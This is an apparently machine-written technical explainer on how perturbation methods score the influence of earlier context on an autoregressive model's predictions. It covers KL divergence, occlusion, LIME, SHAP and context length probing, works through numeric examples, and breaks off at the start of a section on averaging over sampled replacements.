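# Attribution by resampling context in autoregressive sequence models

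## What does it mean to say that an earlier input drives the next prediction?

An autoregressive model gives a probability distribution for the next item of a sequence, conditioned on all the items before it, which are called its context. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known examples, but the items need not be words. *SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) works with the diagnostic trouble codes that a vehicle logs before a failure, a vocabulary of about 29,100 event types. In both cases, someone may want to know which part of the context led to a prediction, such as which sentence of a prompt led to an answer or which earlier fault code raised the probability of the next one. One way to find out is to replace a part of the context with something else, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. The size of that change is the part's attribution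 score.

### Tokens, probabilities and divergence

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most use byte-pair encoding, a procedure that repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols and merges it into one new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. Replacing dc with e then gives ede. After enough merges, most common words are single tokens, while unusual names stay in pieces. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the sentence "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is split into eight tokens, including four for the restaurant's name ("Kr", "usty", "Kr", "ab"). Fault codes are already discrete, so they don't need to be split into tokens this way.

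Given a context, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Once "all" is in place, "the" has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying in this way is the chain rule of probability:

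P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The chain rule holds for every joint distribution, so the factorisation requires no assumptions about language or cars. Errors can come only from the estimates of the individual factors.

Long products of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states the chain rule in that form. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable token. In the example, "all" has a log-probability of −0.82 nats and "the" after it has −0.26, so the pair has −1.08.

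Two more quantities describe a whole distribution at once. Entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(i) log P(i), measures how uncertain the next item is. It is zero when a single token has all the probability. For the four words above it is about 1.21 nats, not far below the 1.39 nats of four equally likely words. KL divergence, after Kullback and Leibler, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

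KL(P ‖ Q) is the average amount by which the log-probability of tokens drawn from P is lower under Q than under P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. With P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.37 nats, and with the two swapped it is 0.51, so anyone who reports a KL score has to say which distribution came first.

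### Unit, substitute, shift

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 existing explanation methods by three decisions: how to remove a feature from the input, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the effects of many removals. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance. The features they consider are mostly defined in advance, like the columns of a table. Text has no such predefined features, so a perturbation method for sequences must first choose which unit to change, then what to replace it with and how to measure the resulting shift.

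A unit is whatever part of the input receives one score. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) allow units to be tokens, sentences or whole paragraphs. Very small units can be meaningless on their own. For example, changing only "usty" in "Krusty" tests how the model handles a misspelling. Analysts therefore often group tokens. In an example from Mindful Modeler, the three tokens of the place name "Palm Coast" count as one unit. Small units can also hide the influence of redundant information. If two sentences of a document give the same date, replacing either one may not change the prediction, because the other still supplies the date. A method that changes one sentence at a time will then score both near zero.

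Methods differ in what, if anything, they put in the unit's place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the unit by masking its tokens so that no part of the network can access them. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compare methods that overwrite a sentence with end-of-sequence markers and one that fills the gap with a second language model's predictions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but leaves its value open, so that any token in the vocabulary could have been there. The replacement distribution is the distribution a method samples from when it draws substitutes at random.

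A score always depends on what replaces the original input. Replacing "Palm Coast" with another town measures how much the prediction depends on which town is named. Deleting the name measures how much the prediction depends on the sentence naming a town at all, mixed with the model's response to a sentence with missing words. Mindful Modeler also notes that replacing places with other places avoids implausible sentences but changes what the scores mean.

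### How far did the prediction move?

The target is the quantity whose change the analyst measures. Suppose a model of fault codes predicts that the next code will be A, B or C with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An analyst replaces one earlier code, and the probabilities become (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Suppose also that code B ends in a breakdown half the time, and A and C each do so one time in ten.

| Target | Before | After | Shift |
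|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of A | −0.357 | −0.357 | none |
| Log-probability of B | −1.609 | −2.303 | falls by 0.693 nats |
| Entropy | 0.802 | 0.802 | none |
| Whole distribution (KL divergence) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.069 nats |
| Chance of a breakdown | 0.18 | 0.14 | falls by 0.04 |

If A is the code that actually came next, its log-probability doesn't fall, so the replaced code looks irrelevant. Entropy doesn't change either, since the distribution is exactly as spread out as before. KL divergence does detect the change. The term for A is zero because log 1 = 0, B contributes 0.2 × log 2, and C contributes −0.1 × log 2, for a total of 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069 nats. The chance of a breakdown also changes, but only because B and C differ in how likely they are to lead to one.

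Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, chose KL divergence because the log-probability of one token ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which may hold many other plausible continuations. Their method gives the model progressively longer stretches of the preceding text, up to 1,023 tokens, and measures how far each prediction diverges from the one made with the longest context. A token's score is how much that divergence drops when the token is added to the context. In a passage that ends "mortally afraid of birds", the large drops came at informative words such as "owl" and "swoop". The method never changes a word in the middle of the text, so a high score means that a token adds information that the words after it lack, and a token whose information recurs later will score low.

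KL divergence has no sign, so it shows that a unit moved the prediction but not whether the unit made the produced token more or less likely. A user who asks why a chatbot wrote a particular sentence usually wants to know the direction of the effect. For text that a model has generated, Cífka and Liutkus themselves suggest a measure tied to the produced token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use such a measure, subtracting the log-probability of the whole response without the unit from its log-probability with the full context. KL over the vocabulary also requires the full distribution, and some commercial models return only the top few log-probabilities or none.

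Measuring a later outcome avoids this. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps one token for a near-synonym, samples 40 complete responses to each version of the prompt, and turns every response into a vector that represents its meaning. The score uses no probabilities. It is an energy distance, which is twice the average distance between responses from different versions, minus the average distance within each version. In vehicle data the natural outcome is the failure itself, and Math trains a second set of outputs to estimate the probability of each of 474 failures from the codes so far. Math measures influence with conditional mutual information, an average of KL divergences.

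Even for a single predicted token, the ranking of earlier inputs can depend on which output score the analyst explains. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explained the same tokens using their probability, their log-probability and their logit (the raw score that the network computes before it normalises over the vocabulary). Over 120 questions, the three rankings of the prompt tokens agreed only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Part of the disagreement comes from the method Nguyen used, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. When an analyst makes one replacement per unit, probability and log-probability must rank the units identically, because a larger drop in one is always a larger drop in the other. The logit can still give a different ranking, because it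 doesn't depend on the scores of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

### Influence on the model and causes in the world

"Drives" is a causal word that can mean either that the model's output depends on the input or that the event recorded in the input caused the event the model predicts.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the values plugged into the algorithm. The plugged-in values cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. Their simplest example is a function of two binary inputs that returns the first and ignores the second, on data where the two are always equal. In that data the second input predicts the output perfectly, but changing it while leaving the first alone has no effect on the output. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the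 notation do(X = x) for setting a variable rather than observing it. With a model, this only requires editing the input and running the program again.

So we can test the claim about the model directly, and every perturbation score is the result of such a test. But the result may not generalize. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes a feature that a function ignores everywhere from one that it ignores only near a given input. A score of zero for one sentence, in one prompt, with one substitute, is evidence only that the model ignores the sentence locally. A different substitute might have changed the prediction a great deal.

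Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish this functional relevance from statistical association, usefulness for prediction, and causal effect in Pearl's sense. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but ice cream does not cause drownings. The same mistake is possible with fault codes. Suppose that a weak battery triggers a low-voltage code and then a sensor code. A good model will lower the probability of the sensor code when the analyst replaces the low-voltage code. The resulting score correctly describes the model, but a mechanic who took it to describe the car would conclude that one code caused the other, when the battery caused both. Causal claims about the car need assumptions that no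 experiment on the model can check. Math's assumptions, for example, include the absence of hidden common causes.

### Why attention weights do not settle the matter

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute attention weights as they run. For each position, these weights are positive numbers, summing to one, that set how much each available position's vector contributes to a weighted average. They require no extra computation, but they can mislead as attribution scores because a vector with a large weight may be short or may point away from the result. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the first token of a text often draws a large share of the attention and adds very little to the output. When they removed tokens in the order suggested by each of four measures, raw attention was the worst predictor of the damage. They left out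 the first token and others like it because removing them distorts the comparison. Whole attention heads, the parallel units that compute the weights, can also contribute little. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off the heads that attend most to the start token had minimal effect on performance on a multiple-choice exam.

An older dispute was about whether attention weights could be different without changing the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) constructed attention patterns very different from a model's own that gave essentially the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that on some of the datasets a frozen attention pattern did as well as a learned one, so changing the attention there proved little about it. Neither result shows that attention measures influence. Cohen-Wang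 and colleagues probably take the most useful position. They found that the plain average over heads worked poorly for some models, but then fitted a coefficient for each head to the measured effects of removing tokens. With those coefficients, attention predicted the effects of new removals about as well as methods that run many removals for every example. Attention can therefore predict these effects with little computation, once enough removals have been run to calibrate it.

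### When the earlier input is the model's own output

As a chatbot produces its answer, each new token is added to the context. In Nguyen's example, a chatbot is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and answers "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", its input already includes "Le chien est", which is highly informative about what can follow. These words will therefore get a large score if they are scored at all. But the part of the request that accounts for "noir" is "black", and a large score for "Le chien est" does not help an analyst identify it.

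Nguyen proposes that every set of scores come with an "Attribution Contract" that states five things: the model score under study, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it, and which features can receive scores. Under a local next-token contract, both the prompt and the answer so far can receive scores. Under a prompt-conditioned contract, the answer so far stays in the input unchanged, but only prompt tokens can receive scores. Under a span-level contract, the prompt is scored against the log-probability of the entire answer. The contract doesn't specify what replaces a token when its influence is tested, so two analysts using the same contract can still disagree because one deletes tokens and the other resamples them.

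In Nguyen's test on short factual questions, the answer so far received 29% of the total attribution under the local contract, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the formatting tokens of the chat template the remaining 36%. Making the answer ineligible also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and on average only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. The percentages come from one small model, one gradient method and answers of at most 16 tokens, and longer answers could well give different results. The ambiguity, however, follows from the chain rule and will arise with any autoregressive model.

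Nguyen calls the resulting error the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a practitioner finds a false statement in a machine-written summary, computes scores for its key word, and sees most of the weight on the preceding words of the summary. A misleading passage in the source document may have led the model to write those preceding words. The scores don't measure that influence, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the source played no part. In other settings, the analyst wants to score the model's earlier output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to find which steps the final answer relies on.

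Holding "Le chien est" fixed while replacing "black" also excludes any influence that the request had on "noir" through those three words. Having the model write the sentence again would include that influence, but the new sentence might not contain "noir" at all. For a span-level contract, Nguyen's rule is to re-score the original answer, since a regenerated one belongs to a different contract.

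## How do occlusion, LIME and SHAP score earlier inputs?

Suppose a prompt states the same fact twice, once near the top and once near the end, and then asks a question that the fact answers. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 if at least one copy is present and 0.1 if neither is. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, the best-known perturbation methods, all switch off parts of the input and rerun the model, but the three methods can score the same copy quite differently.

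One notation covers all of them. Divide the context into M units and write a mask z = (z₁, …, z_M), in which zᵢ is 1 if unit i stays and 0 if it goes. Let f(z) be the target for the masked context, here the probability of the correct answer. The two copies allow four masks:

| First copy | Second copy | f(z) |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 |
| present | missing | 0.9 |
| missing | present | 0.9 |
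| missing | missing | 0.1 |

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one unit at a time. The analyst runs the model once on the full context and once more for each unit with only that unit missing, which takes M + 1 runs. The score is a difference:

φᵢ = f(all units) − f(all units except i)

A positive score means the unit increased the target. The name "occlusion" comes from computer vision, where Zeiler and Fergus (2014) covered patches of an image and observed the classifier's output. For text, the same procedure is often called leave-one-out or feature ablation.

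Each copy of the fact scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Each zero is correct for the removal of one copy, but an analyst who reads them together will conclude that the model didn't need the fact. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* that removing units individually may not capture how they interact. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used leave-one-out as a baseline in *ContextCite*, which traced responses back to sentences of the context. Leave-one-out always finds the single sentence whose removal lowers the response's log-probability the most, but it isn't guaranteed to find the pair whose joint removal does so.

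### Context length probing

Context length probing, the method of Cífka and Liutkus, drops everything before a given point instead of a single unit. If P_m is the prediction from a context that begins at token m, that token's score is:

Δ_m = D(P_full ‖ P_{m+1}) − D(P_full ‖ P_m)

The second copy of the fact is nearer to the question, so we add it first. If we count only two outcomes, the correct answer and anything else, adding it changes the prediction from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). This removes a divergence of 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats, and the second copy gets credit for all of it. Adding the first copy afterwards doesn't change the prediction, so its score is zero.

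Shortened contexts resemble a model's training data more than contexts with gaps do. Developers usually join training documents end to end and cut the result into fixed-length chunks, so many training texts begin mid-sentence. A single run over a stretch of text also returns a prediction at every position in it, so Cífka and Liutkus needed only about N runs to get every prediction in an N-token document at every context length.

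With two sizes of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, they found that scores shrank roughly in inverse proportion to distance. They take this to mean that distant tokens rarely carry information that the nearer text lacks. That seems right, but it doesn't show that models ignore distant text. If a fact appears twice, the first copy would score zero even in a model that used both copies equally.

### LIME

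LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for classifiers. It removes many units at once, in random combinations, and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Pick at random how many units to keep, then pick which ones. Repeat this N times to get N masks.
2. Run the model on each masked input and record f(z).
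3. Give each mask a weight for its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²). D is a distance, for text the cosine distance, and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with at most K non-zero slopes.

The slope wᵢ is the score of unit i. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the K units with Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the slopes' absolute values and so sets many slopes to exactly zero. They then refitted the nonzero slopes by ordinary least squares.

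For the duplicated fact, the simplest version uses all four masks with equal weights. The average of f is 0.9 when the first copy is present and 0.5 when it is missing, so that copy's slope is 0.4. The second copy has the same slope, and the intercept is 0.3. The fitted line predicts 1.1 for the full prompt, 0.7 with one copy and 0.3 with none. It is off by 0.2 on every mask, and 1.1 is not a valid probability.

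Proximity weights change the scores a good deal. If the full prompt has weight 1, each one-copy prompt 0.5 and the empty one 0.1, both slopes fall to 0.16 and the intercept rises to 0.63. As the kernel narrows further, masks with several missing units lose their influence on the fit, and the slopes approach the occlusion scores, which are zero. The drop from 0.4 to 0 comes entirely from the kernel width, which the user chose. The limit K also affects the result. If the user asks for one unit, the explanation gives one copy a positive score and omits the other, although the two are interchangeable.

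The original LIME treated a text as a bag of words, so removing a word removed every occurrence of it. If we treat our two copies as one unit in this way, their joint score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This suited the classifiers of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". An autoregressive model's output depends on the positions of words, so methods for language models usually mask words, phrases or sentences at particular positions.

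The ContextCite method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues is a close descendant of LIME for language models. It samples masks uniformly, deletes the chosen sentences from the context, and fits a Lasso regression without proximity weights. It also fits the logit of the response's probability, log [p / (1 − p)], instead of the probability itself. The logit has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can't predict anything impossible. On this scale, the fit to our four masks gives the full prompt a probability of 0.96, which is still wrong but at least possible. (This is the logit of a probability, not the raw score that a network computes for a token.)

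Lasso works here because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues could therefore estimate slopes for a context of 98 sentences from 32 masks. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are fewer masks than slopes.

### SHAP

SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It borrows from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings among its members. The idea is to let the members join in a random order and pay each one the average amount by which the total rises on arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to the inputs of a model:

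φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of units that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the units in S come before i.

The two copies can be added in two orders. In either order, the first copy added raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and scores 0.8, and the second scores 0, so each copy averages 0.4. Context length probing in effect uses one order, from the nearest unit to the farthest, with a KL divergence as the target.

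Lundberg and Lee's case for SHAP rests on a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that assign one number to each unit and add the numbers up, and they require three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores sum to the difference between the full input and the empty one.
- Missingness: a unit that was absent to begin with gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

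Only the Shapley values have all three properties. Occlusion violates local accuracy in our example because its scores sum to 0, while the difference to explain is 0.8. The equally weighted fit also violates it, because it predicts 1.1 for a prompt whose actual value is 0.9.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every possible mask, and 20 sentences have more than a million. Permutation sampling, one of two common shortcuts, follows the definition directly. It draws a random ordering, starts with every unit missing, adds the units one by one and credits each with the change it causes in the model's output. Averaging each unit's credit over many orderings gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. Within any single ordering, the credits sum to the difference between the output with every unit present and the output with every unit missing.

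KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's linear fit returns exactly the Shapley values if we drop the limit on the number of slopes and replace the proximity weights with

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where k is the number of units present and C(M, k) is the number of masks with k units present. With ten units, a mask that removes one unit has a weight of 0.1, and so does a mask that removes all but one. A mask that removes five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's kernel favours inputs close to the original. The Shapley kernel gives just as much weight to a unit almost on its own.

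For the full and empty masks, the formula divides by zero, making the weight infinite, so the line must pass through both points. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, approximates this with a weight of one million. It also samples masks in proportion to the kernel, because a long input has too many masks to list. In our example, the intercept must be 0.1 and the slopes must sum to 0.8, so each copy gets 0.4. The fit therefore predicts 0.5 for a prompt with one copy, where the true value is 0.9.

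SHAP and the equally weighted fit agree on 0.4 only because there are two units. With three copies of the fact, SHAP gives each about 0.27, a third of 0.8, while the equally weighted fit gives each 0.2. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 paper on the same connection, found that the choice of kernel strongly affects how non-linear effects are divided among the inputs. It also found that the regression estimated Shapley values more accurately than averaging over sampled orderings. The test models were decision trees, so this may not carry over to language models.

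### What stands in for a missing unit

None of these formulas specifies how to compute f(z) when a unit is missing. The original LIME set a missing word's count to zero in text and greyed out a missing patch in images. ContextCite deletes the sentence's tokens and joins the remaining text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) keeps the position and puts a mask token there.

SHAP's definition specifies how to fill in missing units, but implementations seldom follow it. Lundberg and Lee define f(z) as the model's expected output given the units that are present, so the missing units should take values that fit the rest of the input. Such values are hard to sample, so Lundberg and Lee offered two simplifications. One draws the missing values as if they were independent of the rest, and the other replaces them with a fixed average.

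*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the official version the conditional value function and the version with independent draws the marginal one. The two agree in general only when the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence never are. In the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL", if the state is removed, independent draws will produce "Palm Coast, WA". Conditional draws will almost always restore "FL" because the city indicates the state, so removing the state changes very little.

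The choice between the marginal and conditional versions can decide whether an ignored input gets credit. The function that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum used returns its first binary input and ignores the second, on data where the two are always equal. If both inputs are 1, and 0 and 1 are equally common, the marginal version gives the first input 0.5 and the second 0. The conditional version gives each 0.25, since learning either one reveals the output. Marginal scores describe what the function computes, while conditional scores describe what an observer could infer, so a positive conditional score doesn't prove that the model used the input.

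### From one token to a whole response

To explain a single predicted token, the analyst sets f(z) to that token's log-probability (or its probability, as above). For a whole response r₁, …, r_n, the usual choice is the log-probability of the original response under the masked context:

f(z) = Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | masked context, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

The response stays fixed, so one run of the model is enough for each mask. To explain one statement in the response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues sum over only that statement's tokens and leave the earlier part of the response in place.

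Occlusion scores and Shapley values are both linear in f, so the scores for a response's individual tokens add up to the score for the whole response if the target is the log-probability. Opposite effects on different tokens can cancel in that total. Miglani and colleagues explained the completion "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" for a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast. The city's Shapley value was +1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The city made golfing much more likely and hiking much less likely, but the three values sum to −0.07, so a single score for the list would make the city seem almost irrelevant.

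Summing has a different problem when the response contains reasoning. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz object that the usual procedure discards the scores of earlier generated tokens before summing the rest. The procedure therefore misses any influence that passes through an intermediate step, as did holding "Le chien est" fixed in the translation example.

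*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) covers models that return only text. The target then has to be a number computed from the replies, such as the similarity between the new reply and the original. LIME and SHAP work as before, but their scores also depend on the similarity measure.

### Why the two copies get different scores

| Method | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
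| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Context length probing | 0 | 1.76 nats |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear fit, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| SHAP | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The methods disagree because they measure the effect of a copy of the fact in different situations. Adding a copy raises the probability by 0.8 if the other copy is missing and has no effect if it is present. Occlusion measures the effect only with the other copy present. SHAP averages the effects in the two situations equally, and a linear fit averages them according to its weights. Context length probing measures the effect of the second copy with the first missing, and the effect of the first with the second present.

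Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of several conflicting explanations is correct, because each follows from its own assumptions. But one is often better for a particular purpose. An editor who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know what happens if one copy is removed, and occlusion correctly shows that nothing changes. Someone who has found a leaked password in a response needs to know every place it could have come from. For that person, occlusion's two zeros are dangerous, and SHAP's equal scores are a much better guide. Context length probing suits a reader who wants to know how much earlier context the model needs.

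SHAP also has a limitation, because it can give the same scores to redundant sentences and to sentences that are both needed. Suppose each sentence instead holds half of the information, so the answer has probability 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. Occlusion now gives each sentence 0.8, but SHAP still gives each 0.4. A user who sees two scores of 0.4 can't tell whether deleting one sentence would leave the probability at 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. The equally weighted fit also keeps its slopes of 0.4, and only its intercept changes, from 0.3 to −0.1.

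### Can a sum describe a transformer?

LIME and SHAP give each unit one score. Reading these scores as additive means expecting that removing a unit with a score of 0.4 will lower the output by 0.4. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers are the wrong kind of function for this reading. In an additive model, each token t has a fixed weight w(t), and the output is b + w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ). The paper proves that a transformer can't compute such a sum over all possible sequences, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

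The proof uses a text that repeats one word. Given "perfect perfect perfect", an additive model must add the word's weight three times. A transformer's attention instead computes a weighted average, with weights that always sum to one. If the transformer has no information about position, every repetition supplies the same vector, so the average is that vector regardless of the number of repetitions. The next layer then also receives identical inputs, so the same holds at every layer, and the output for three repetitions must equal the output for one. The additive model still fails to match the transformer when a word's weight can depend on its position in the text.

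The proof leaves out the positional information that real transformers have, which could in principle let a network count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues think that no network of reasonable size could learn to do so for every sequence, and they tested this on unmodified models. They generated texts from a vocabulary of ten words with known weights, trained several models on them, and tested the models on sequences that consisted only of the word "perfect", whose true weight was 1.5. As the sequences got longer, simple fully connected networks tracked the growing sum well, while the transformers' outputs stayed almost flat. SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were above 1.5 per word for short sequences and below 1.5 for long ones.

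This last result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. The transformers had not learned the additive rule, so scores that departed from the rule may have described the models correctly, even though they were wrong about the process that generated the data. The test sequences were also unusual. The training texts averaged about 15 words, drawn independently from the ten, so a text made only of "perfect" would almost never have come up.

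Shapley values do not assume an additive model. They are well defined for any f, and the 0.4 for each copy of our fact is a true average of that copy's effects, even though those effects don't add. The error is using that average to predict the effect of a particular removal. The theorem is also about all possible sequences, whereas an explanation only has to cover the masked versions of one prompt, where a function may be close to additive even if it is far from additive in general.

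Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the effects of removing different sentences often add up. In one of their examples, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences mattered, and removing both changed the logit by nearly the sum of their separate effects. But sentences in an article tend to be more self-contained than words in a sentence, and the logit scale was chosen to suit a linear fit.

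With single words, the mismatch is easier to see. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens at a time and used each method's scores to predict the change in a classifier's output. Their own alternative, SLALOM, had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. SLALOM gives each token two scores, a value v and an importance s, and combines them as attention does:

F = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp s(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(tⱼ)

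F is the log-odds of the answer. This form fits our duplicated fact almost perfectly. If each copy is one token with value 2.2, and the rest of the prompt is one token with value −2.2 and an importance 5 lower, the model predicts a probability of about 0.90 with one copy or two, and 0.10 with none. It can't represent the two half-facts, which raise the output only when both are present. If neither sentence changes the output on its own, both must have the same value as the rest of the prompt, so the average stays the same when both are included.

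An explanation needs a score for the pair to capture that case. Kang and colleagues fit a model that includes scores for groups of units, and assume that only a few groups matter. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" separate positive sentiment scores, though each word is negative without the other. In our examples, the fitted score for the pair is −0.2 if the sentences are redundant and +0.2 if they are both necessary, so it distinguishes the two cases that SHAP does not. On long inputs, their method reproduced model outputs up to 20% better than methods with one score per unit. However, it produces a list of groups, which is harder to read than a coloured sentence.

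The objection has influenced some teaching. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, advises students to use LIME and SHAP cautiously on transformers and to prefer gradient methods. The caution is sensible, but the argument doesn't support the preference, because Leemann and colleagues also count gradients and Integrated Gradients among the methods that rest on a linear model. On their deletion test, both did far worse than SHAP, which matched SLALOM. That test checks only the order of the scores, so the objection seems to matter a lot for their exact sizes and much less for their ranking.

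### How current toolkits implement the methods

Few analysts now write these algorithms themselves. Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch models, takes a prompt template with slots and scores each slot's content as a unit. The user supplies a replacement for each slot, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" or "Seattle" for "Palm Coast", or a list of names to draw from at random. Related slots, such as a name and its pronoun, can share one score.

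Captum's current reference page, *LLM Attribution Classes*, lists feature ablation, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP score inputs only by their effect on the complete response, while the other methods can also score them by their effect on each response token. If the user doesn't supply a response, Captum has the model write up to 25 tokens and explains those.

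Inseq, a library for models that generate text, uses Captum's occlusion code and takes the absolute value of each score, so the result, like a KL divergence, is never negative. Interpreto (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) scores whole words by default, and its default target is a token's raw logit.

| Toolkit | Methods from this section | Default unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, exact and sampled Shapley values | Chosen by the user | Signed, log-probability |
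| Inseq | Occlusion, LIME | Token (for occlusion) | Absolute value (for occlusion) |
| Interpreto | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | Word | Logit |

With these defaults, three people who run "occlusion" on the same prompt and model can get three different rankings. They can remove most of the differences by setting the same unit, target and replacement. Inseq also includes ReAGent, which replaces a token with plausible alternatives from a language model, so the user doesn't have to choose a fixed substitute.

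## Why replace an input with sampled alternatives instead of deleting it?

Deleting part of an input removes information, but the remaining text may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. If the prediction changes, the cause could be the missing information or the unusual text, and you can't tell which from a single score.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review classifier, which assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills out short texts to a fixed length, lowers the probability to 0.890. On a log-odds scale, the comma then appears to be worth 2.5 bits. But replacing the comma with the word "a" gives 0.977, a difference of only 0.1 bits from the original,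 so most of the drop came from the padding token rather than the loss of the comma.

Deletions that break a sentence's grammar can distort the scores of whole groups of texts. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive, but most deletions break the grammar and flip the label, so even "a" gets a high score. In a negative sentence, the same deletions don't change the label, so every word scores near zero. The scores reflect how the classifier responds to bad grammar more than which words carry the sentiment.

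Special tokens avoid this problem only if the model was trained with them. Kim and colleagues didn't test BERT's mask token as a baseline, because their classifiers had never been trained with it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token for each language model it studies, turning "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and claims that this introduces no off-distribution artifacts. That is plausible for a model like BERT, which was trained on masked text, but doubtful for a model trained only to predict the next token.

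### Averaging over replacements

The remedy is to fill the gap with items that could have stood there and average the model's output over them:

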